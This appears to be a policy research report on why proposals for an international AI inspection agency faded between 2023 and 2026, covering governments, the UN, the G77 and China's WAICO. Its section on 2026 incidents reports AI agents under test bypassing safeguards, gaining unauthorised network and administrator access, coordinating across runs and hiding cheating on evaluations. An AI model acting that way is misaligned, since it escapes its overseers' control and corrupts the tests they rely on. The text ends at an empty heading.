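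Leicht uses the EU's AI Act to show how high-level political attention can endanger an agreement. The Act began as a technical law on a marginal subject. When ministers and heads of government took an interest, they reopened earlier compromises and almost stopped it from passing. It did pass, but the EU had a parliament and established procedures to get it through. Treaty negotiators would not have these, so the comparison may understate their difficulties.

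Leicht's answer on Intelsat matters most for explaining the retreat. The United States and its allies set up this satellite communications organisation in the 1960s, and some researchers have proposed an AI body modelled on it. Leicht replies that American foreign policy has changed since then and the United States is now unwilling to make even minor concessions to allies. If he is right, the obstacle depends partly on who governs in Washington, so it does not show that an agency would have failed under any president. His other point about the United States, that it can regulate AI at home, applies equally to the Biden administration.

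Leicht advises against waiting for a crisis and wants researchers to prepare short proposals that officials could adopt piece by piece in an emergency. He thinks the Treaty of Versailles shows how badly leaders can negotiate when they are under political pressure and ignore experts.

### Had other bodies already taken the work?

On 21 March 2024, ten months before Trump returned to office, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* observed that the search for a single institution had already "faded". It forecast that AI would instead be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge. Climate change has one, made up of treaties, the IPCC, development banks, funds and groups of cities.

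The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, saw practical advantages in this arrangement. Different institutions could work on science, standards, access and security at the same time. Membership could vary, with everyone discussing principles and a smaller group agreeing on stricter rules. Governments could also make progress without treaties, which they are slow to ratify. But the institute acknowledged that nobody would be responsible for filling gaps between institutions, and that a government that disliked one institution's rules could turn to another or found a rival.

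The forecast has turned out well. By the end of 2025 governments had added the UN Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and the institute network to the bodies that already existed. It is less clear that those older bodies had left an agency nothing to do. Their positions in early 2024 were as follows:

| Body | What it had done on AI | Why it was not an inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency | Recommendation on ethics, adopted by 193 members in 2021 | Voluntary, with no means of enforcement |
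| OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | AI principles; records of AI incidents | Still working on a system for reporting incidents directly |
| G7 | Code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Not binding, and no body assessed compliance |
| Council of Europe | Draft of a binding treaty | Negotiators disagreed on whether it covered companies |
| Global Partnership on AI | Expert research for 29 members | Its terms excluded developing norms or policy |

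The last entry shows that a body can be active in a field without governing it. France and Canada first proposed the partnership, and people at the UN expected it to work on governance. Backovsky and Bryson report that the first Trump administration insisted on the clause about norms, and that the partnership's steering committee then treated governance as a subject its experts could not study. Bryson was one of those experts and found the experience frustrating, so this account may be partial. Backovsky and Bryson concluded in 2023 that neither the partnership nor its competitors were ready for the role that international governance required.

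Crowding is therefore a good explanation for why few governments wanted another forum for principles, but a poor one for the absence of inspectors, since no existing body was doing inspections. The Carnegie Endowment itself gave other reasons for doubting an IAEA for AI. Private companies led the field and had little profit incentive to slow down, the United States and China were racing, and neither country yet feared the mutual destruction that had led the nuclear powers to accept limits. Carnegie still wanted some monitoring, in which governments could report on their own compliance and review one another, as they do on human rights. This would require much less trust than admitting inspectors.

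The older bodies may still have contributed indirectly. A government that disliked the idea of an agency for other reasons could point to half a dozen existing organisations and ask what a new one would add. The Biden administration did this in April 2024 when it opposed new UN institutions.

### What developing countries asked for

Developing countries negotiate at the UN largely through the G77, which speaks jointly with China. Its statements on AI changed remarkably little while other governments moved from Bletchley to New Delhi:

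- On 25 May 2023, three days after OpenAI's statement, Cuba's delegate asked for preferential access to advanced technologies and an end to "discriminatory restrictions". The G77's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023) does call for norms and standards on AI, but for the purpose of speeding up development.
- In February 2024 Uganda's delegate wanted the UN to lead on AI governance and wanted training and technology for poorer countries, according to the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024).
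- In August 2025, when the General Assembly founded the panel and the dialogue, Iraq's delegate presented the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which put provisions on capacity-building "first and foremost" among its priorities.
- In July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue, Uruguay's delegate delivered the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which treats AI as a development issue above all and asks for lasting help with training, institutions and finance.

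None of these statements includes a request for inspections, and neither does China's resolution of July 2024, which was about capacity-building. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), listed 28 sponsors, most of them developing countries. The Assembly adopted it unanimously, according to Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*.

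The G77's silence about an agency does not show that it opposed one. Its joint statements contain only what more than 130 governments can all accept, and its delegates were commenting on texts that did not propose an agency. Some members went further on their own, such as Panama, which called for independent audits in 2025. The G77 was also friendlier to UN institutions than the United States was, and in August 2025 it asked for "comprehensive international frameworks", though it wanted these to respect national sovereignty.

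The G77 came closest to setting conditions for its support in May 2026, when it said that discussions of oversight "can only be meaningful" alongside real efforts to close technological divides, including cheaper technology and better access to finance. The 2023 proposals for an AI agency did not offer such help in exchange for oversight, which made them unattractive to countries whose main complaint was that they had too little AI.

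Belfield tries to correct this by giving his proposed agency a second task of sharing access to AI and helping countries build skills and computing capacity. But he also wants to bar countries without certified regulation from importing the best chips. That would look to many G77 members like one of the discriminatory restrictions they complained about in 2023.

Offering countries access to AI in exchange for inspections might not work. The Carnegie Endowment points out that countries accepted strict conditions on nuclear technology because they had no alternative supplier. If the United States attached inspections to its AI exports, China could offer AI without them. The bargain would probably need both countries to set similar conditions.

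Developing countries' priorities help explain why the UN's new bodies focus so much on access and training. They do less to explain why there is no inspectorate, because the G77 could not have admitted inspectors to American data centres even if every member had wanted to.

### Which arguments came before the retreat?

Most of the objections were published early. The table gives an early example of each, though others may have raised some of them first.

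| Argument | Early example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Access and training should come first | G77 | May 2023 |
| Governments do not agree on the danger | Stewart | June 2023 |
| Institutions take too long to build | Foreign Policy | June 2023 |
| The IAEA is a bad model because it failed | Watson | June 2023 |
| Inspectors cannot contain software | Afina and Lewis | June 2023 |
| AI needs several institutions | Carnegie Endowment | March 2024 |
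| Rivalry gives governments and companies reasons not to cooperate | Carnegie Endowment | March 2024 |
| Enforcement depends on the great powers | Wasil | November 2024 |
| Middle powers have no leverage, and governments differ on how much AI matters | Leicht | 2025 |
| AI has no all-or-nothing threshold like the bomb | AI Frontiers | June 2025 |

The arguments of May and June 2023 all predate Sunak's remark that July that an IAEA equivalent was a long way off, so they cannot be excuses invented after the idea had failed. The UN advisory body later gave several of the same reasons for not copying the IAEA. It is harder to establish whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Sunak did not mention any of these critics, and a government that disliked the thought of foreign inspectors did not need the critics' arguments to reject them.

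Leicht's arguments need more care because he made them when the outcome was known. Some describe conditions that certainly existed earlier. The Biden administration's resistance to new UN institutions in 2024, for example, fits his claim that the United States saw little to gain. But his claim that Washington had stopped making concessions to allies describes 2025, so it cannot explain why the search for a single institution had faded by March 2024.

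## Who stopped asking for an agency, and who went on?

By 2025 the best-known supporters of an international AI agency had mostly stopped asking for one. Altman left it out of his main policy appeals in Washington that year, then raised it again in New Delhi in February 2026. No British government adopted the idea, and Guterres supported the weaker bodies that member states were willing to create. Researchers and campaigners kept calling for an agency, some with plans far stricter than OpenAI's. China founded its own intergovernmental AI organisation, without inspectors.

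### Altman and OpenAI

Of the three founders who wrote OpenAI's 2023 statement, Altman has left the clearest record of his later views. Sutskever left the company in May 2024 and started another. Brockman stayed, and in 2025 he helped fund a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws, though that is weak evidence of his view on an international body.

Altman still wanted an international agency to test the most powerful systems when he appeared on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, a year after the statement. He preferred an agency to detailed laws because he expected anything written into law to be wrong within twelve months.

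His emphasis changed that July. In an op-ed for *The Washington Post*, Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI or authoritarian governments would, and that there was "no third option". He wanted an American-led coalition to work on security against theft, infrastructure, export policy and international norms. On norms, he mentioned his earlier suggestion of an agency like the IAEA, but called it "just one potential model" and offered two others. Governments could link their AI safety institutes and set up an investment fund to help pay for computing capacity in countries that followed "democratic AI protocols". Or they could create a body like the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names and does not carry out inspections.

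The fund improved on the 2023 statement in one respect, by giving governments something in return for following rules. But a coalition of like-minded countries would not have covered China. Altman accepted that safety would require talks with Beijing, but did not say what he would ask Beijing to agree to. He told Axios that the democratic world needed to "win here" (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). He was therefore already describing AI as a race more than three months before Trump's election and six months before DeepSeek released R1.

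In March 2025 OpenAI advised the White House on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, did not mention an international agency. His requests included:

- a partnership in which companies would work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and get relief from state laws;
- export rules that sorted countries into three tiers, with China and its partners in the third and cut off from American AI;
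- a "Compact for AI" that would give American allies easier access to capital and supply chains, with common security standards for data centres.

The 2023 plan had also begun with voluntary steps by companies, but these were meant to lead to compulsory rules. Lehane offered the partnership partly as a way to avoid such rules. He also wanted industry to develop security features built into chips, to keep American chips from reaching China. Belfield had wanted such features to support international monitoring.

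Lehane was answering a question about national policy from an administration that disliked international bodies, so his silence about an international agency is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed. It is better evidence of what they thought was worth asking for.

Altman testified before Congress on 8 May 2025 for the first time in two years, at a Senate hearing about winning the AI race. He stressed that ill-considered regulation should not leave American efforts "slowed down" (Fortune, 2025), and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a notable shift in his stance. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needed NIST's help with standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025).

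The contrast is sharpest on licensing, where Altman changed his opinion, or at least the one he gave in public. In May 2023 he proposed an American or global agency that could take away a developer's licence. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". One guess, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* on the blog thezvi, is that he was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood.

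Altman did not do the same with the agency. On 19 February 2026 he told the New Delhi summit that "the world may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally and respond rapidly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Neither that account nor Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026) reports him mentioning the powers he listed in 2023, such as inspections, audits and limits on deployment.

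"May need" is also more cautious than the "likely to eventually need" of 2023. Yet Altman now thought early versions of superintelligence could be only a couple of years away, which by the founders' own reasoning should have made the need for inspectors more urgent. His position still differed from the US government's, since Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. In July 2026 Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" that would share AI with countries that followed its rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

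### Britain after Sunak

Sunak lost the general election of July 2024 to Keir Starmer's Labour Party. He had told Parliament a year earlier that an IAEA for AI was a long way off, so Starmer inherited no plan for an agency. Starmer at first promised more domestic regulation than Sunak had, and Labour's manifesto included binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

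In January 2025 Starmer adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth. Its author was Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit. Starmer said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. A month later his government renamed the AI Safety Institute and declined to sign the Paris statement. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill for the promised rules.

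Starmer postponed a domestic AI law, but he had no plan for an international agency to abandon. He kept the testing institute, the most durable thing Sunak had built. However, Britain did much less under Starmer than it had in 2023 to bring other governments together over the dangers of frontier AI, which was a loss for supporters of an agency.

### Guterres follows the member states

Guterres said in June 2023 that only member states could create an agency, and his later conduct is consistent with that. In 2024 he backed his advisers' recommendations even though they left out an agency, and once states agreed to a panel and a dialogue, he promoted those.

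Guterres spoke at an AI conference in Shanghai three years after his first remarks on the subject. He said that every nation needed a say, and that governments had now created a forum for this, the Global Dialogue (Guterres, 2026, *Secretary-General*). He also asked for common approaches to testing and risk assessment. The governance he called for was "inclusive, networked, and anchored in international law", which is a very different arrangement from a single agency.

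He spent more of the speech on development than on oversight. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to train people in developing countries, and he was about to recommend a global fund for the same purpose. The advisory body had proposed both in 2024.

This looks like a change of emphasis, since Guterres did not say that an agency was a bad idea. Earlier that month in Geneva, he had asked for common methods to verify frontier systems. If a Secretary-General campaigns for a body that member states have declined to create, he may also lose their help with the bodies they have created. But Guterres was never strongly attached to inspection, since the IAEA was only one of the three models he named to the Security Council in 2023.

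### Stricter plans from outside government

Support for an agency lasted longer among people who held no office. In September 2024, the same month the UN advisory body declined to recommend an agency, Belfield set out five phases for building one. The national institutes would test frontier models, then develop their network. In the third phase, governments would use the AI summits to agree on safeguards. An agency would then monitor compliance and, finally, try out audits and inspections of data centres. He thought this might take years or decades. The third phase depended on the summits remaining focused on safety, but they had lost that focus by the Paris summit five months later.

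Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023. Most would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, usually far less than the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. The choice of threshold can determine whether a model like DeepSeek-V3 is covered, because DeepSeek trained it with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the number in Biden's order.

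| Proposal | Threshold (operations) | Would it have covered DeepSeek-V3? |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Yes |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Yes |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Yes |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | Not by computation alone |

The highest of these thresholds is 10,000 times the lowest. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed the lowest, wanted governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it.

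OpenAI's founders had proposed supervising companies like their own, but several of these plans would have taken frontier development away from such companies. Tolga Bilge proposed letting only a joint international laboratory develop models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and banning everyone from developing one above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The second limit is barely higher than Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Miotti and Wasil proposed giving a multinational consortium sole rights above 10²⁴ operations. Under either plan, DeepSeek could not lawfully have trained V3 on its own.

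In March 2025, a month after Vance's speech in Paris, Scholefield and colleagues suggested a treaty that would give the job to an international network of AI safety institutes. Two of the team work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group concerned with threats to human survival. Under the treaty, auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management, and the network could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. This would move the institutes from the third step of the scale, joint testing, to the fifth and sixth.

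They accepted that the science of testing was immature. Britain's institute had said that tests could not certify a system as safe. A worrying score does not prove danger either, because a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. The review describes two responses. One is to design tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could carry out the steps with a model's help. The other, which Miotti and Wasil favoured, is to make developers prove that a model is safe. This would let inspectors act despite poor tests, but it would also stop most frontier development until the tests improved. The American and Chinese governments seem unlikely to have agreed to that in 2025.

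Mark Robinson proposed an agency closer to the original idea, convened by the UN and in place by 2028. That left about three years to found it, but the advisory body had estimated in 2023 that verification alone would take more than three years. Gomes was still arguing for an institution like the IAEA in April 2026.

Two public appeals in the autumn of 2025 reached many more people than these papers. In September Maria Ressa, who later became co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the General Assembly's high-level week. In it, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never allow, with strong enforcement. They included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, whom the three founders had thanked in their 2023 statement.

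In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Neither appeal included a design for an agency. The signatories of the October statement did not say who would detect a secret project or what would happen to the people running it. But a ban needs at least as much checking as a licence, and OpenAI's founders had argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance. The campaigners were now asking for more than OpenAI had, and they gave less detail about how it would work.

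### China's organisation without inspectors

China pursued its own approach from the start. In October 2023, about a week before Guterres appointed his advisory body, Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. China supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, a position the Biden administration would not take. But the initiative also strongly emphasized national sovereignty. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) identifies that principle and the treatment of AI as a global public good as the groundwork for what followed.

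On 26 July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The White House had published its plan to win the AI race three days earlier, although China must have prepared its proposal before then. At the conference where it proposed WAICO, China also released a 13-point action plan. The Jamestown Foundation (2026) says the plan covers both AI infrastructure and norms for using AI.

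*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records that 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present. Five more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026). SESEC lists 37 members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, with Belarus, Serbia and Georgia in Europe. The list does not include India or any member of the institute network except Kenya.

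Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. It restricts WAICO to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

- matching members that need AI technology with those that can supply it;
- helping members build skills and capacity;
- coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- encouraging joint research and open-source AI;
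- promoting global governance in line with the work of the UN;
- cooperating with other international organisations.

None of these involves inspecting companies or checking what governments have declared. The third could eventually move WAICO to the fourth step of the scale, setting standards, but the others belong on lower steps. WAICO's role is roughly comparable to the IAEA's work promoting nuclear technology, but it has no equivalent of the IAEA's safeguards. It is not an international AI agency by the definition used here, although it has a treaty, a headquarters and a secretariat.

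Its other rules fit this modest role. A Council of all members decides by consensus, or by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, compared with eighteen for the IAEA's statute. Members pay dues, and the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals as long as the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. An inspectorate that took money from the companies it inspected would have little credibility, but such funding matters less for a body that arranges training and supplies of technology.

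### A public service or a sales channel?

Chinese official media say WAICO answers the needs of developing countries. Science and Technology Daily's *WAICO* (2026) calls it a milestone and presents China as no longer a passive follower of international rules. Guterres was also favourable, calling WAICO the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

The praise has some substance. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that China plans about 5,000 training places through centres run with regional groups such as the African Union. Chinese companies also publish capable models that anyone can download and run cheaply. The G77 had long been asking for training and affordable technology.

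Sceptics see China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a way of spreading Chinese influence. Cronin, writing for the Hudson Institute in Washington, warns of a "tech trap" that would follow the debts some countries took on under China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees Beijing moving from building infrastructure to remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert opinions from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 thinks WAICO could make state control of information seem normal. However, he considers China's leadership so far more aspirational than real.

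Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, is sceptical in a different way. She thinks WAICO may mostly group together projects that China already ran with individual countries, and that Chinese standards will spread through the models people use rather than through documents. Some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones, and she thinks WAICO could help if it encouraged better testing.

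Blablová's account fits the agreement best, because most of the organisation's functions concern supply, training and cooperation. In August 2026, a month after the signing, it was still too early to judge. Chatham House sees an early threat to the organisation's appeal in reports that Chinese agencies had discussed whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese models.

WAICO could make a real inspectorate harder to build later, because governments that can get training and models through WAICO will have less reason to accept inspections in return. But China has shown that a treaty organisation for AI can go from proposal to signature in under a year, which the advisory body had not thought realistic for an agency.

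Calls for inspectors faded most among people who needed something else from governments. OpenAI wanted relief from state laws, Starmer wanted investment, and Guterres wanted member states to support the panel and the dialogue. This doesn't prove that any of them kept quiet for that reason, but researchers and campaigners, who had less to lose, went on asking and often asked for more. China's efforts had produced an organisation by July 2026, but China had never aimed to let inspectors in.

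## Which causes fit the order of events and the return of the demand in 2026?

Most explanations for the retreat sound plausible on their own, but three tests help separate them. The simplest is timing, because a cause must come before its effect. The second is to compare countries: if Washington held other governments back, those less exposed to its influence should have behaved differently. The third is to see what had changed when the retreat reversed, which is more informative, but reversals are rare. In 2026 demand for international oversight of AI returned while Trump was still president and the United States and China were still rivals, so neither fact can fully explain why demand had faded.

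### The order of events

| Date | Event | Explanation it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI's founders propose an international authority | – |
| 25 May 2023 | The G77 asks for access to technology | Developing countries' priorities |
| June 2023 | Critics dispute the IAEA comparison and the evidence of danger | Weak proposal |
| 4 July 2023 | Sunak calls an IAEA for AI "a long way" off | Loss of champions |
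| 21 December 2023 | The UN advisory body puts verification more than three years away | Expected refusal |
| 25 March 2024 | Its members concede that an IAEA-style body would be premature | Expected refusal |
| April 2024 | The Biden administration opposes new UN institutions | American policy |
| 21 May 2024 | Leaders in Seoul look forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France | Turn of the summits |
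| July 2024 | Altman calls an agency "just one potential model" | Loss of champions |
| **19 September 2024** | **The advisory body declines to recommend an agency** | – |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the presidential election | American policy |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office; DeepSeek releases R1 | American policy; rivalry |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks at the Paris summit | American policy; turn of the summits |
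| March 2025 | The UN starts its savings programme | Lack of money |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan; China proposes WAICO | Rivalry |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly founds the UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | – |
| 24 September 2025 | Kratsios "totally" rejects global governance of AI | American policy |
| December 2025 | The institute network drops "safety" from its name | Turn away from safety |

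Trump's election, R1, the Paris summit and the UN's savings programme all came too late to cause the deferral of September 2024. The new name for the French summit, Starmer's election and Altman's change of emphasis came before the deferral, but they could not have caused the members' concession in March 2024. The remaining possible causes are older: a thin proposal, no agreement on the danger, poorer countries' interest in access, the American preference for voluntary commitments, and a rivalry with China that had already led to export controls in 2022.

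The members saw some need for regulation. They wrote that the development of AI "cannot be left to the whims of markets alone", as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported.

One of the later causes, Trump's return to office, might have had an effect before it happened. He was already running for president in 2023, and officials who thought he would win may have avoided proposing an agency he was sure to reject. But the advisory body did not give this as a reason, and the Biden administration was itself resisting far weaker institutions.

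The critics' objections, published in June 2023, came first, but that alone doesn't make them a cause, and nobody has shown that they changed a government's mind. Because the advisory body had left the question open, the deferral did not settle it, and later events could have kept governments from returning to it in 2025.

The dates don't help much in sorting those later events, because Trump took office, DeepSeek released R1 and Vance spoke in Paris within 22 days. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute that February, a few weeks after Starmer had adopted a plan for economic growth. Going by the timing alone, the new name could be due to Trump, DeepSeek, the mood in Paris or Starmer's own priorities.

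### Governments less exposed to Washington

China is the most useful comparison because it does not take direction from the United States and has voiced its own concern about AI. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China told the Council in July 2023 that AI should not become a "runaway horse". If American opposition had been the only obstacle, China could have proposed an inspectorate, even if its only motive was to embarrass Washington. Instead, it founded WAICO, which has no inspectors.

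Russia has shown no more interest. In September 2026 its delegate told the Council that states should decide on AI controls at national level, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he calls verification practically impossible because developers may keep their most advanced work secret and the technology spreads quickly to many users. Critics made much the same point about software in June 2023.

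At home, the EU gave its AI Office compulsory powers over companies, which suggests that its members did not object to binding oversight as such. But they did not propose an international body with similar powers, and several signed the Paris statement, which had no provision for inspections.

The governments that asked for something stronger were mostly small. Ecuador's foreign minister raised the idea of an international regulatory body in December 2024, and Panama's foreign minister called for independent audits in September 2025. Both countries use the US dollar and are within Washington's influence, but neither has a frontier AI company. A government's willingness to accept inspectors may therefore depend more on what it would have to let them inspect than on how close it is to the United States, though two countries are not much evidence.

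The comparison has a serious weakness, because every government knew that an agency could achieve little without American consent. Even independent governments may have kept quiet because they expected the United States to refuse. China's behaviour counts against blaming the Trump administration alone, but it is also what one would expect if rivalry between China and the United States was the real obstacle.

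### The incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. The UN Scientific Panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the panel examined, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The agents bypassed the test's safeguards, coordinated between separate runs, and gained unauthorised internet and administrator access. Some hid their attempts to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations.

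Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that people could lose control of an AI system if it had the wrong goal, could pursue it, and worked in a setting that did not stop it. Researchers had warned of this combination for years, and it had now appeared "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel also found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it doubted that better versions of existing practices would be enough once agents could understand safeguards and plan around them.

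Anthropic and Google also disclosed safety incidents, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. On 23 September the Australian prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### Ten days at the UN

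The panel published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders were gathering in New York. According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. These mentions were not necessarily calls for oversight, but they show that AI had moved up the agenda.

On 16 September Guterres warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reports. The same day Ivonne A-Baki, one of eight candidates to succeed him, called for governments to regulate AI as they regulate nuclear weapons. She told the news agency AFP that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future, in a story carried by Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated,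 also described herself as a very good friend of Trump.

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that proposals for international oversight of AI were a "globalist scheme". He compared people who feared AI to those who had warned about global warming, and said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution. Roytburg adds that Trump had earlier called the existential threat from AI a "hoax".

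Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had meanwhile called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China supported the call, although Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump even with Xi.

The Security Council met on 23 September at France's invitation. It had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. Kratsios, who had "totally" rejected global governance a year earlier, now said that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, asked countries to work together and to give development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*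 (2026) summarises China's position as a call for shared global governance.

French and British ministers had moved further than either power. In the Council's debate of September 2025, according to a United Nations summary, France's delegate hailed a technological revolution and pointed to the Global Partnership on AI, while Britain's David Lammy said the only way forward was "resilience". A year later, the French foreign minister wanted countries to write common rules within the UN and establish a mechanism for global AI governance. 尚 and 谭 report that Britain's foreign secretary said people would get the full benefits of AI only with regulation in place. Short news summaries can exaggerate such a shift, but both countries' speakers put much more weight on control in 2026, although the US president was the same in both years.

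### Oversight without an agency

Four outside speakers briefed the Council on 23 September: Bengio, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were also invited, but the accounts of the meeting do not list them among the speakers.

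Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the four wanted. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds Bengio's call for licensing. The table places their requests, and others made that month, on the scale of institutional strength.

| Who | What they asked for | Highest step |
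|---|---|---|
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reports | Setting standards |
| Delangue | Stronger standards for disclosing incidents, perhaps with mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did | Setting standards |
| More than 20 leaders | Binding safety measures | At least setting standards |
| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of incidents and a way to report them | Setting standards, or verifying if the licences were international |
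| Amodei | Common tests; a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; ways to verify states' commitments | Verifying |
| A-Baki | Regulation like that of nuclear weapons | Probably verifying |

News reports do not mention any of the four speakers asking the Council for a new agency. Altman had told the New Delhi summit in February that the world might need something like an IAEA, but he does not seem to have repeated this to the Council. A-Baki's comparison came closest to such a request, but she did not describe an institution.

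Yet the requests, though not for an agency, covered most of the six functions that the UN advisory body had outlined in 2024 for a possible agency. Altman wanted standards, Delangue wanted better monitoring, Amodei wanted verification, and all but A-Baki and the European leaders wanted incident reports. Guterres and others would soon ask for versions of the remaining two functions, coordinating accountability after an accident and promoting peaceful uses.

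They may have been cautious because Trump had denounced international oversight the day before. They may also have thought that existing bodies could do the work. Incident reporting needs only an agreed format and a recipient, and governments can test models through their own institutes. Verification is harder to divide among existing bodies, because a state will not accept results from a foreign institute it distrusts. The reports of Amodei's speech do not specify who would do the checking under his proposal.

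### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which had both declined to support binding measures, reached the most concrete agreement. Their officials had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, the Chinese commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November.

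*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a channel for either side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The US-China AI talks were still due on 17 November, and it is unclear whether they took place that month.

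An incident channel relies on each side to report its own accidents. It is closer to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow than to the IAEA, and belongs on the second step of the scale. Still, it shows that the Trump administration, which objected to "global governance", did not object to every arrangement with a rival, and that rivalry did not rule out cooperation on accidents.

It also complicates the reversal test, which works best if the rivalry stayed the same while demand changed. The two countries were still competing, but relations had improved. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Trump as remarkably warm to Xi and reports that the two leaders extended a trade truce by two months. This improvement may explain some of the new willingness to discuss AI risks.

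### The calls of November

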